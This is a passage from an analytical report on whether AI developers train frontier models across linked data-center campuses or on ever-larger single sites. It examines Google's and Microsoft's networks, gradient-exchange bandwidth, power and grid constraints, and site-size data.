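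Koley and Singh also write that Google distributes "AI workloads across campuses" over a wide-area network to overcome the power limits of any single site, because data is much easier to move over long distances than electricity. To make this practical, Google had to deal with the short bursts of traffic that AI work produces. These can last less than a millisecond, so conventional monitoring, which checks a network every 30 seconds, usually misses them. Google now measures traffic at intervals of under a millisecond and divides its wide-area network into separately controlled parts, so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest.

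This is clear evidence that Google pools the capacity of several campuses, but weaker evidence that it pretrains single models across them, because "AI workloads" could include answering users' questions or the parts of reinforcement learning that need little communication. Siman-Tov and Singh are more specific, writing that Google uses Jupiter to connect sites for very large training runs, but they do not name a model trained this way or give the number of chips or the distance between sites.

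### What a million chips would mean for the record site

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications needed to compare Google's design with the record site. Each TPU 8t can perform 12.6 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second. The chip is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so its 8-bit speed should be about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, equal to that of 3.2 H100s.

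| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One full Virgo fabric, 134,000 chips | about 430,000 | 29% |
| One million chips | about 3.2 million | 216% |

If Google spread a million chips evenly over eight campuses, each campus would have about a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2, but together they could train a model more than twice as fast. The largest training run would then no longer take place at the largest site. But the design would also let Google put several fabrics on one campus, and its planned Goodnight site, at 2.0 million H100-equivalents, would have room for four.

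No published run has yet used the design at this scale. When Google announced TPU 8t in April, the chip was not yet generally available. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat writes that the system can provide "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips, meaning that doubling the number of chips nearly doubles the speed. He gives no measurements from a cluster of that size. His figure of over 97 percent goodput is a design target, and he does not specify how many chips it applies to.

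In Google's simulations of Decoupled DiLoCo, a single group of 1.2 million chips reached at most 58 percent, which suggests that 97 percent would be hard to achieve in a synchronous run of that size. Dividing the chips into independent learners would help, but Google's researchers say they are still "exploring" such methods, according to the newsletter Data Center Richness.

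## What do Microsoft's Fairwater network and other linked clusters do in practice?

Google has named models that it trained in several data centers, but has not said where those data centers are. Microsoft has disclosed which sites it is linking and a good deal about the network, but nobody seems to have publicly identified a model trained across those sites.

The two sites share a design called Fairwater. One is near Atlanta, Georgia, and began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The other is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft finished its first data center in June 2026 and expects to open a second in 2028, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). GeekWire puts the distance between them at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km), about the same as in Nvidia's test between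 Chicago and Virginia. They are separate sites under any definition, so a training run on both would settle the doubt that remains about Gemini.

### The network inside one site

Each Fairwater site houses its GPUs in a large two-storey building, because stacking the racks shortens the cables between them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes the GPUs as connected in a "single flat network", where each can reach any other at 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) through only two levels of switches.

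*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, describes how two levels of switches can be enough for a very large cluster. A fast switch today has 64 ports of 800 Gbps each, and splitting every port into eight gives 512 ports of 100 Gbps. Each first-level switch then uses 256 ports for GPUs and 256 for second-level switches, and each second-level switch connects to 512 first-level ones. That joins 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs. Eight such networks run in parallel, and each GPU sends an eighth of its data through each. With unsplit ports, even three levels would connect only 65,536 GPUs.

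Lockwood thinks Fairwater probably works this way. But Microsoft describes "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs on one flat network, more than this arrangement can connect at full speed, so some groups of GPUs presumably have less bandwidth between them.

The same engineers designed a protocol called MRC, which spreads each transfer over many paths. If a link fails, the sender stops using it within tens of microseconds, without waiting for the switches to agree on a new route. MRC also has an extension for sending data between clusters. If Microsoft uses this extension between Atlanta and Wisconsin, the sender will react to failures more slowly, because a signal takes at least 11 milliseconds to make the round trip, but it would still react much faster than ordinary internet routing does.

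A power cut could be harder to avoid, because Microsoft chose the Atlanta site for its reliable grid connection and left out backup generators and batteries for the GPUs. It expects power to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year. Unless Microsoft used fault-tolerant software like Meta's, an outage in Atlanta during a synchronous run on both sites would stop the GPUs in Wisconsin too.

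### The AI WAN

Microsoft connects its Fairwater sites through a fibre network it calls the AI WAN, which is separate from the one that carries its ordinary cloud traffic. The network also connects older AI supercomputers, and Microsoft plans to add other sites under construction. It uses both new cables and cables Microsoft had bought years earlier. In one year, the company added 120,000 miles of fibre, increasing its total by more than a quarter.

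Microsoft's 120,000 miles of new fibre is almost five times the circumference of the Earth, so it can't be the length of the route. Network operators usually count every strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft does too, 120,000 miles would be enough for about 85 pairs of strands between Atlanta and Wisconsin. Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW cluster sends 50 terabits per second (Tbps) through each pair, and at that rate 85 pairs could carry more than 4,000 Tbps. The real figure must be lower, since the new fibre is spread across the United States, but the calculation suggests Microsoft could find enough fibre for a fast link.

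Microsoft's stated capacity is much smaller. At the company's Build conference in 2025, Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said the AI WAN supported "up to 400 terabits of network bandwidth", as Lockwood quotes him. Each GPU at a Fairwater site can send 800 Gbps, so 500 GPUs sending at full speed would fill a 400 Tbps link.

Two linked sites therefore can't behave like one flat network, even though Microsoft calls them a "virtual supercomputer". The training software has to keep most of the traffic inside each site. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described such a division on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, with model parallelism (splitting one copy of the model among chips) and data parallelism across the Atlanta campus, and the WAN then used to include Wisconsin. He said: "You literally run a training job with all of them getting aggregated." Guthrie added that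 a network of one petabit per second, or 1,000 Tbps, would link two Fairwater buildings in the Atlanta area. That link between neighbouring buildings would have at least two and a half times the capacity he had given for the whole AI WAN.

### One job or a shared pool

Microsoft describes the network's purpose in two ways. Alistair Speirs, a general manager for Azure infrastructure, called it "a network of sites supporting that one job". In *Infinite scale*, Guthrie describes an "elastic system" that allows "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads", including pretraining, fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. Both of Microsoft's articles include both ideas, and neither presents them as alternatives.

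But the difference is large for the largest training run. Suppose the two sites have equal capacity and pretraining a model would take 200 days at either one.

- **One job.** Both sites process part of every batch and exchange gradients after each step. If the link is fast enough, pretraining takes little more than 100 days.
- **A shared pool.** Atlanta pretrains the model alone, which takes 200 days. Meanwhile, Wisconsin fine-tunes an older model, generates data and answers users' questions.

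Both sites are busy in either case, and satellite images would look the same. The sites act as one training cluster only in the first case. In the second, they are two clusters that share a scheduler, and no pretraining run can go faster than it would at the larger site alone.

Reinforcement learning falls in between. Wisconsin could write the answers for a model that Atlanta updates, but this would not make pretraining any faster.

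The network's size is some evidence that Microsoft wants to be able to run single jobs across sites. Sending a finished one-trillion-parameter model from one site to another takes only 40 seconds at 400 Gbps, a thousandth of the AI WAN's stated capacity, so a pool that mostly moved models would hardly need more. But Microsoft also stores exabytes of data for its AI work, and sending one exabyte would take 231 days at 400 Gbps, compared with less than six hours at 400 Tbps. A company that often moved its training data between sites might want a very fast network even if it never split a pretraining run.

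The network's mix of users is another reason to expect it to work as a shared pool of computing. Microsoft says they include OpenAI, its own AI Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products. On the podcast, a Microsoft speaker said that the Atlanta site would also generate data and serve users over its lifetime, and would not always have a single workload. To devote both sites to one job, Microsoft would have to clear other customers' work from both at once.

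Microsoft also promises that linked sites can finish jobs in weeks instead of several months. Linking two equal sites can at most halve the time. The rest of the speedup would have to come from more sites, newer chips or better software.

### How long would one exchange of gradients take?

For a model with one trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, the gradient is 16 terabits. With two sites, each has to send the equivalent of one gradient to the other. If all 400 Tbps were available in each direction, sending it would take

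16 terabits / 400 terabits per second = 0.04 seconds

Latency adds 6 to 12 milliseconds. The lower figure is the time light takes to travel through 1,100 km of fibre, and the higher one is the delay if each kilometre adds as much as it did in Nvidia's test. The whole exchange would take about 0.05 seconds, or 1 percent of a 5-second training step.

The real time is unknown because Microsoft has not published the capacity between Atlanta and Wisconsin. Guthrie's 400 Tbps was for the whole AI WAN, which he said could combine data centers "around the world", and other sites and customers need part of it. It is unclear whether he counted both directions together. He gave the figure months before the Atlanta site opened, though, so the network may have grown since. Microsoft puts the total capacity of its Azure network at 18 petabits per second, 45 times Guthrie's figure, but most of that may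 serve other purposes.

The table shows how much the answer depends on a training run's share of the 400 Tbps, assuming a latency of 10 milliseconds and chips that sit idle during the exchange.

| Share of the stated capacity | Bandwidth | Time for one exchange | Compared with a 5-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 Tbps | 0.05 s | 1% |
| A quarter | 100 Tbps | 0.17 s | 3% |
| A tenth | 40 Tbps | 0.41 s | 8% |
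| A hundredth | 4 Tbps | 4.0 s | 80% |

A tenth of the stated capacity would probably be enough, because the chips can do much of their computing while the gradient travels between the sites. With a hundredth, the transfer would take too long to overlap fully with computing, and Microsoft would do better to synchronise the sites less often. With the settings Google tested for Decoupled DiLoCo, a model of this size would need only about 35 Gbps, less than a ten-thousandth of the stated capacity. So the unknown bandwidth determines which training method Microsoft would have to use, but has little effect on whether the two sites could train a model of this size together.

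Much larger models would be harder to train across campuses. Microsoft says it designed the network to support models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". At 200 trillion parameters, sending the gradient would take 8 seconds even with the full 400 Tbps. A training step would normally take longer too, so this might still be workable, but it would leave little bandwidth for anyone else.

### Has Microsoft trained a model across both sites?

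When Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, it could not yet have trained a model across the two sites. It finished starting up the equipment in Wisconsin only in April 2026, according to TMTPost's *微软美国威斯康星州数据中心投运*, a short Chinese news report. GeekWire's article on the announcement describes the sites as already linked, which may have been true of the fibre, but the Wisconsin campus was not yet fully running. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Builds for Two Worlds* reports that Microsoft had expected the first operations there in early 2026.

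Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, was more careful at the time, saying that developers would need to train across several regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. Google had already reported training Gemini in several data centers, so he overlooked it unless he meant much longer distances than Google's.

In the second half of 2026, Microsoft's public statements put more weight on using capacity well:

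- In September, Rani Borkar, who heads Azure's hardware division, called on the industry to judge AI infrastructure by its "useful yield" as well as its size, according to Microsoft's *The New Imperative for AI Infrastructure* (2026). One measure of this is the number of tokens produced per dollar.
- In October, D'Sa and Borkar (2026), in *Scaling Azure infrastructure through open collaboration*, summed up their subject as infrastructure that makes intelligence "accessible and affordable".
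- In November, Kishan (2026), in *Ignite 2026*, introduced Maia 300, a chip for running finished models. Microsoft expects it to produce 40 percent more tokens per watt than leading GPU systems.

This emphasis fits a shared pool of computing power better than a single giant training run, but it is weak evidence about what the Fairwater sites are doing. Microsoft wrote these statements largely for companies that rent computing power, few of which will pretrain a frontier model. If OpenAI were using both sites for one run, it might not want Microsoft to say so before the model was ready. The Wisconsin site has been fully open for less than six months, so a model trained on both sites since then could easily still be unreleased.

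### GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's later disclosures

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the computing power for the model "was not available as part of one cluster", and added, "We had to go to multicluster training" (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, before any Fairwater site was open.

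Tootoonchian was using "cluster" for a group of chips with its own internal network. Two such groups can be in neighbouring buildings or in different states, and he did not say which. His statement shows that the run was too large for any one cluster OpenAI could use, but not that it was too large for one campus or for the record site of the time. From August 2024 until after the model's release, the record sites on Epoch AI's list belonged to Google and SpaceXAI, so OpenAI could not simply have moved its run there.

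Tootoonchian said that for a further tenfold increase, OpenAI would above all need better ways to keep a run going when parts fail, because GPT-4.5 had been at the edge of what the company's existing software could manage. He did not stress distance as a difficulty. The same discussion included a remark about a future in which 10 million GPUs work on one AI system, but not necessarily all in contact with each other. That arrangement would be closer to DiLoCo than to synchronous training.

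A paper on power use in AI training gives another hint. Lockwood quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes the machines in a large synchronous job as filling most of a data center, or "even multiple datacenters in the same grid". Data centers on the same grid can be far apart. Georgia and south-eastern Wisconsin, for example, both belong to the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. OpenAI's phrase would therefore fit Fairwater as well as two buildings on one campus.

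OpenAI's most detailed disclosure since then concerns training inside a cluster. Araujo and colleagues report that MRC has been used to train recent frontier models in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest clusters, and they show measurements from a pretraining job on 75,000 GPUs. If these were GB200 or GB300 chips, like those at Fairwater, the job used about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that the Atlanta site had 370,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, so the job would have needed only about half of the site's capacity. Larger runs may exist, but this one did not require a second campus.

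Two OpenAI network engineers discussed the same system on the company's podcast in May 2026. In the episode's transcript, StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), they mention that Microsoft builds Fairwater data centers for OpenAI. All their examples of GPUs working in lockstep are inside a single building, with several thousand switches and millions of optical links. They had good reason to focus on the network inside the building, since most of the parts that can fail are there rather than on the link to another state.

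### Campuses that only look like linked sites

Reports about other developers do not always distinguish between several buildings and several sites. GeekWire, for example, wrote that Amazon was taking "a similar approach" to Microsoft's with Project Rainier in Indiana, but it described Rainier as seven buildings on more than 1,200 acres, which is one large campus. That campus, in New Carlisle, has held the record several times. If Amazon joins all seven buildings for one training run, the run becomes larger, but a cap on the site would still apply to it.

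Suppliers expect more developers to train across separate sites. Lockwood notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has introduced networking equipment for "scale-across", his term for connecting data centers to one another. A proposed change to NCCL, the software that Nvidia's GPUs use to exchange data, would let it account for which data center each chip is in. With such tools, a developer would no longer have to build its own system as Google did.

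*WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that WhiteFiber, a much smaller company than Microsoft, began offering customers a linked cluster in October 2026. It combines the GPUs of two data centers 83 km apart. The link runs over 12 strands of existing fibre and carries 136 Tbps, about a third of the figure Guthrie gave for Microsoft's whole AI WAN. WhiteFiber guarantees a round-trip time of 0.9 milliseconds, about 8 percent more than light needs to cover that distance in fibre both ways.

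At 136 Tbps, sending the gradient of a one-trillion-parameter model would take about 0.12 seconds, which is fast enough for synchronous training. It is unclear whether anyone will use the link for that. WhiteFiber is marketing the product to banks, hospitals and governments, and advertises that work can continue if one data center goes offline. Lagonsin does not give the number of GPUs or name a model trained on them. So far, the company has built a fast and apparently affordable link over a distance at which two campuses would count as separate sites. A developer with far more chips could copy it.

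## Why would a developer link campuses instead of enlarging one?

If a company as small as WhiteFiber can build a fast link between two campuses, the largest developers can too. They could also put the same chips on one property. The people who build and study these clusters hold three different views about which they will choose:

- **Replacement.** Power, land or permits run out in one place, so developers put new capacity elsewhere and link it.
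- **Enlarging first.** Developers take the largest site they can get, and link only when it is not enough.
- **Addition.** Developers link their sites and still make each one as large as they can.

Suppose a developer wants 6 GW for one training run. In the replacement view, it can't get more than 1 GW in any one place, so it builds six sites. In the enlarge-first view, it gets 5 GW in one place and links a second site for the remaining 1 GW. In the addition view, it builds the 5 GW site, then a second 5 GW site, and plans a 10 GW run.

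The largest site is smallest in the replacement view, but linking is not the cause if no place offers more than 1 GW.

### When one place runs out

In an October 2024 interview, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich called training across data centers "inevitable". Semafor's report on the interview, *Microsoft Azure CTO* (2024), described the ageing US grid as one of several factors that would put a "de facto cap" on the size of a data center. Russinovich thought the linked data centers would probably have to be near each other, but a year later Microsoft announced its link between Atlanta and Wisconsin, 1,100 km apart. Microsoft explained the distance by saying that land and power made it "more attractive – and at this point necessary" to spread the work.

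In September 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that synchronous training at a single site was reaching "a breaking point" because of construction times, permits, regulations and power. The largest clusters then had about 100,000 GPUs. The record size for a single site has since grown almost 15-fold, so the limit was much further off than "a breaking point" suggests.

Network companies now make a similar argument. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks for clusters that have outgrown a single data center. DriveNets' white paper *Scaling AI Clusters Across Multi-Site Deployments* also starts from data centers that are reaching their limits. Cisco, Marvell and DriveNets all sell equipment for linking sites, so they have an interest in the conclusion. A single campus can also hold far more than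 the 100,000 accelerators in Shilov's title, since Colossus 2 had about 440,000 chips in June 2026.

Some of this equipment may never carry a training run that spans several sites. *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers* (Shilov, 2026) describes Marvell's plan to let cloud companies pool their data centers according to workload. A company can do that while keeping each job at one site.

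### Enlarging first

Epoch AI expects developers to secure as much power as possible at each site and "only resort to decentralized clusters when no other option is available". In October 2025, it forecast that developers would build single sites of up to a gigawatt, and that for clusters of more than 10 GW they would prefer to link locations of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

This leaves open the range from 1 to 10 GW, where the largest sites of the next few years will probably fall. In the article's subtitle, Epoch AI predicted that developers would reach "multi-gigawatt levels" before decentralising training. That version has held up better, since Colossus 2 has passed 1 GW. Even above 10 GW, the forecast allows for individual sites two or three times as large as today's record.

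Epoch AI's later work fits this view. In June 2026, it described clusters of several linked campuses as "uncommon today" and said they had been demonstrated only at smaller scales than the largest clusters. It interprets the size of the largest single site as a measure of what the industry is "willing and able to build" in one place.

Developers can also search widely for a large site, because a training cluster does not have to be near its users. Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data center operations, told Data Center Dynamics in 2024 that the company would "move to the power and bring the fiber in, if we're going big". Wyoming is one possible location. The data center company Crusoe is building a 1.8 GW campus there and says it designed the campus to grow to 10 GW.

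### Linking sites that are already large

Microsoft's actions fit the addition view better than Russinovich's argument does. In *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025), Microsoft described the Wisconsin site as its largest AI data center so far and announced that it was building several identical ones to link together. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft planned and built the two largest data centers in the world at the same time.

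Microsoft's Scott Guthrie told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, that the company tries to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. That is equivalent to growing 3.2 to 4.6 times a year, while the largest single AI site has grown 3.3 times a year. A developer that wants to grow at the upper end of that range needs both larger sites and links between them.

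A developer that decides to link campuses still has technical reasons to choose a few large sites over many small ones. With DiLoCo, model quality falls as the number of separately trained copies rises. A ring of four sites also needs fewer links than a ring of 23, and each larger site is more useful on its own if the developer later wants to split the work differently.

Meta also seems to want both linked campuses and a very large one. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) presents Meta's work on "scale-across" networks while the company is building its 5 GW Hyperion campus. However, Meta may not intend to pretrain one model across its campuses.

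Nadella wants to keep "scaling in time" instead of building everything at once, because each new generation of chips needs different power and cooling and he wants to avoid getting stuck with one design. A developer could build in stages at a new site or by adding buildings to an old one that still has land and power.

### Is power easier to get in several places?

Epoch AI's argument for linking campuses starts with the idle gas plants in its 10 GW example. The best location was the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, which has about 800 MW to spare and produces only 2 percent of what it could in a year. A developer that wants 10 GW of such capacity has to build at multiple sites.

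However, 800 MW is only the most that Epoch AI found at an existing plant. Developers can get more if someone builds new supply. Colossus 2 uses about 1,250 MW for its computing hardware alone, and Meta has arranged for 7.5 GW of new gas-fired power for Hyperion.

The idle plants run when the grid is short of power, and at those times the data centers beside them would have to cut back. Epoch AI cites a finding by Norris and colleagues that the existing US grid could supply 76 GW of new data centers if they throttled their chips for 22 hours a year. If all 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW example throttled at the same time, a training run across them would lose 22 hours. If each site throttled at a different time and the others waited for it, the run could lose up to 506 hours, or almost 6 percent of the year. Software that can continue without one site, or give it less work, would avoid most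 of that loss.

Relying on such plants may become harder. PJM operates the grid in Maryland and all or part of 12 other states. Its capacity auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a regularly updated map of AI sites. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, the grid is likely to need its reserve plants more often.

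**Connection queues** are a weaker reason to link campuses than they first appear. Epoch AI reports that requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, while Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt site can take two years or less to build. In the 10 GW example, all 23 sites would still exceed that 200 MW threshold, because each needs at least 300 MW. A developer would need more than 50 sites to keep each request below 200 MW.

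Even a small site can wait years for power. In October 2026, Microsoft withdrew from a planned 50 MW data center in Loughton, England, that was due to open in early 2027. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that grid officials did not expect to supply the site until the 2030s and that its builder called the problem "London-wide". Linking campuses helps a developer avoid such places by combining whichever sites can get power soonest, though those sites don't have to be small.

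**Utilities** may prefer several moderate loads to one huge one. A utility that builds power lines for a single 5 GW campus could lose a lot of money if demand for AI falls or its customer goes bankrupt. With smaller loads in different regions, it could find new customers more easily. The risk is much greater with young companies than with an established one like Meta. Epoch AI thinks this is probably one reason why OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build data centers.

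**Grid stability** gets harder to maintain as a site grows, because a fault can suddenly disconnect several gigawatts at one point. Spreading the load across campuses solves that local problem, but total demand on the grid can still drop suddenly. In a synchronous run, a failure at one site can leave the chips at every other site idle, and idle chips draw only about a third of their peak power. If a 10 GW run paused, total demand could fall by several gigawatts within moments. All 23 sites in Epoch AI's analysis are on the same large eastern grid, which would have to absorb the change.

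The capacity of power lines is a firmer limit. The strongest US transmission corridors carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. A 10 GW campus would need more than one of them, or its own power stations. China, India and the European Union have high-voltage direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 GW, so this limit is partly specific to the United States.

### Local opposition

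Americans' opinion of data centers has worsened. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Pew survey from summer 2026 in which 54 percent of US adults considered data centers mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January. In a Gallup survey from March, 71 percent opposed building AI data centers in their area.

Neither figure shows that people would accept a smaller data center more readily. A developer that spreads out has to persuade more communities and will probably face more disputes, but each dispute matters less to the whole project. Suppose each proposed site has a 90 percent chance of approval, independent of the others. A developer with one site has a 10 percent chance of getting nothing. With 23 sites, the chance that all are approved is only 9 percent, but on average about 21 are, and the developer can look for replacements for the other two.

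So far, opposition seems to have stopped few of the largest projects. AIAIAI.FYI lists 8 contested, blocked or cancelled projects, compared with 96 sites that are operating or under construction. Some of the 8 may still go ahead. However, AIAIAI.FYI does not claim that its list is complete, and developers may have dropped other projects before anyone reported on them.

### What is easier on one campus

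On a single campus, a developer does not have to coordinate schedules, saved copies of the model and data exchanges between distant sites, or deal with failures in the long links between them. But broken chips are the bigger problem, and a single campus has just as many of them.

A single campus also has "stragglers", chips that work but are slower than the rest. Patel and colleagues point out that if one chip runs 10 percent slower, an entire synchronous run slows by 10 percent. In a training run by ByteDance, stragglers gradually reduced useful computing from 40 to 30 percent of the chips' peak speed. Stragglers may even delay linked sites less if the sites synchronise only occasionally, because a brief slowdown at one site then has fewer chances to hold up the others.

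Permits are easier to get for one campus. Linked sites fall under different local rules and need skilled workers in several places, and a new cable between them may need permission from several states. Patel and colleagues write that permits and digging make up most of the cost of a long fibre route. But fibre already runs beside many American roads, railways and power lines, and Microsoft reused cables it had bought years earlier. The extra permits are therefore a larger obstacle for a developer without its own network.

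A single campus also leaves more freedom to change training methods. It can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need constant communication between all the chips. Training is currently moving toward methods that need little communication, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A developer unsure whether this will last can protect itself by making its linked sites large. If a new method needed constant communication, the developer could still run it on 2 GW of chips at a 2 GW site, but on only 300 MW at a 300 MW site.

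The time lost by linking campuses can cost more than the network. The buildings and chips in Epoch AI's 10 GW example cost $240 billion. If linking wastes 5 percent of their time, the loss is equivalent to leaving about $12 billion of equipment idle, roughly three times the cost of the network including transceivers. A developer should be willing to pay up to about $12 billion extra to get the same power in one place.

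A developer should not wait long for a single large campus, though. If the chips are useful for five years, a 5 percent loss from linking sites equals three months of training. A single campus that opens more than three months after the linked sites will therefore do less training over the life of the chips. Large power projects can easily be that late. Hyperion's wait for its power stations, for example, has set back Epoch AI's projection by about a year. Linked sites can be late as well, but those that are ready can start without the others.

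### The facts on which the views part

If the power available to one site stays near 1 GW, linked campuses will replace larger single sites. If it reaches 5 GW or more, developers can keep enlarging single sites for several years. In 2024, John Ketchum, the chief executive of the US utility NextEra, thought that some sites could easily support 1 GW, but that 5 GW would "take some work". Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW in 2030, which they note is more than any existing industrial facility uses. Today's largest AI site is still within the range of existing industrial facilities, such as the aluminium smelter in Bahrain, which uses 1.6 GW.

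The United States as a whole is not close to running out of power for AI. Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and that 30 GW is about 5 percent of the country's generating capacity. Its researchers argued in a December 2025 newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The difficulty is getting several gigawatts to one site on time, and developers with enough money have begun to do this by paying for new power stations.

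**How much efficiency does linking cost?** If N equal sites lose a share e of their time by linking, they train faster than the best single site only if each has at least

1 / (N × (1 − e))

of that site's capacity. The table gives the result for three levels of loss. Nvidia's test over 1,000 km lost about 4 percent. A loss of 20 percent is close to what DiLoCo cost with eight copies of a small model.

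| Time lost by linking | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52% | 26% | 13% |
| 20% | 63% | 31% | 16% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

If linking wastes 4 percent of computing time, two sites can match the best single site when each is slightly more than half its size. If the loss is this small at full scale, efficiency will decide the choice only when a developer can get the same total power either way at about the same time. In that case a single campus is better, as Epoch AI expects. But if linking wastes half the computing time, developers will accept a long wait for a larger site.

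Epoch AI forecast in August 2025 that the largest training runs would use 4 to 16 GW by 2030, but it did not model whether anyone could supply that much power. A 5 GW site could support a 4 GW run, but a 16 GW run would need more than three sites of that size.

A developer might link campuses if a single site can't grow fast enough to meet its training needs. The computing used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If the record site grows 3.3-fold a year and runs get 1.4 times longer, the computing available for a run grows 4.6-fold, so larger sites and longer runs could account for nearly all of the growth. If power shortages slow the record site's growth to 2.3-fold a year, the combined rate falls to 3.2-fold. After three years at that rate, developers would need almost four times the computing that one record site could provide, assuming training computing kept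 growing fivefold a year.

Developers may have spare capacity to use first, since the largest machines up to 2025 had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed. But runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects developers to reach the limits of running smaller clusters for longer soon. It predicts that the largest clusters will need about 5 GW by 2030 and will probably span several data centers, perhaps in different places.

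Demand for a single huge pretraining run could also weaken. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing in a 10 GW cluster would go to synthetic data and reinforcement-learning rollouts, which scattered sites can handle. Developers would then have less need for either a network like Microsoft's or a record-size site. The cost and speed of getting power would largely determine how big each campus became.

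## Do the developers that link their campuses build smaller ones?

Google built smaller campuses for about two years, but it is now building much larger ones. Microsoft has linked its two Fairwater sites and still plans one of the largest sites in the world. These two developers have disclosed the most about training across several campuses, so if linking replaced large sites, they should have the smallest ones.

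The table compares them with the other large developers, using Epoch AI's site-by-site data from June 2026. Data on later changes comes from newer Epoch AI pages and a September copy of Epoch AI's dataset published by the visualisation group Globaia (2026). Sizes are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Tracked sites, June 2026 | Largest in mid-2026 | Largest at the end of November | Largest planned by the end of 2028 |
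|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 17 | Columbus, 0.22 | Pryor, 0.64 | Fort Wayne, 2.9 |
| Microsoft | 7 | Fairwater Atlanta, 0.77 | Fairwater Atlanta, 0.77 | Fairwater Wisconsin, 4.5 |
| Meta | 6 | Prometheus, about 0.6 | Prometheus, 0.77 | Hyperion, 2.8 |
| Amazon, for Anthropic | 3 | New Carlisle, 0.69 | New Carlisle, 0.82 | New Carlisle, 1.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | Colossus 2, 1.11 | Colossus 2, 1.48 | Colossus 2, 1.8 |
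| OpenAI's partners (Oracle, SoftBank, G42) | 8 | Abilene, 0.51 | Abilene, 1.02 | New Mexico, 5.1 |

Microsoft and Google have the second- and third-largest planned sites. OpenAI's partners have the largest, and OpenAI has also trained a model on several clusters.

### Google's two years of small campuses

In August 2024, Google's Papillion campus held the record. By mid-2026, Google's largest site had only a fifth of the record holder's capacity. Its total capacity had kept growing, because it was adding chips at many campuses at once:

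- From March 2025 to mid-2026, the combined capacity of its tracked campuses grew about 3.6-fold, from 0.40 to 1.45 million.
- Its largest site grew 2.8-fold, from 0.08 to 0.22 million.
- The record grew 5.6-fold.

Google's groups of neighbouring campuses were about as large as some rivals' single sites. The three around Columbus, Ohio, had 0.52 million in mid-2026, and the four in Nebraska and Iowa had 0.51 million. OpenAI's partner Oracle had the same amount on one property in Abilene. Some analysts count such a group as one unit. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's Columbus sites together exceed 1 GW, about half of it for AI.

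Google's computing was also spread more widely than other developers'. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each developer used in December 2025. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million H100-equivalents, and Google's largest tracked site could have supplied 13 percent of that. The figure is 22 percent for OpenAI, 40 percent for Anthropic and 45 percent for SpaceXAI. It is 17 percent for Meta, but the five additional buildings that opened at Prometheus within weeks would have raised it to about 40 percent.

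Google provides the best evidence that linking can replace large sites. Its campuses were small while its total capacity was growing, and it reported training Gemini 2.5 in several data centers. But Google may have linked its campuses because it already had many of them, built partly for its other services, rather than kept them small because it could link them.

Google's largest sites have since started to grow quickly. At Pryor, Oklahoma, Google converted a warehouse into an AI data center. When the building opened in September 2026, the site grew from 26,000 to 637,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026). Epoch AI expects Goodnight to reach 2.0 million in October 2027, or 2.3 million in the September dataset, which would put it close to Cedar Rapids, the projected record holder. Epoch AI's forecast for Fort Wayne, Indiana, rose from 1.4 million in June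 to 2.9 million by September, with the last building opening in mid-2028.

Better chips account for part of this growth. Each building at Google's Omaha campus has 79 MW for computing. The first opened in 2024 with 40,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects the fifth to hold 400,000 in 2028. But the new sites are also due to have more power, with 1,006 MW at Goodnight and 863 MW at Fort Wayne, compared with 368 MW at Pryor today.

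### Microsoft's second look at Wisconsin

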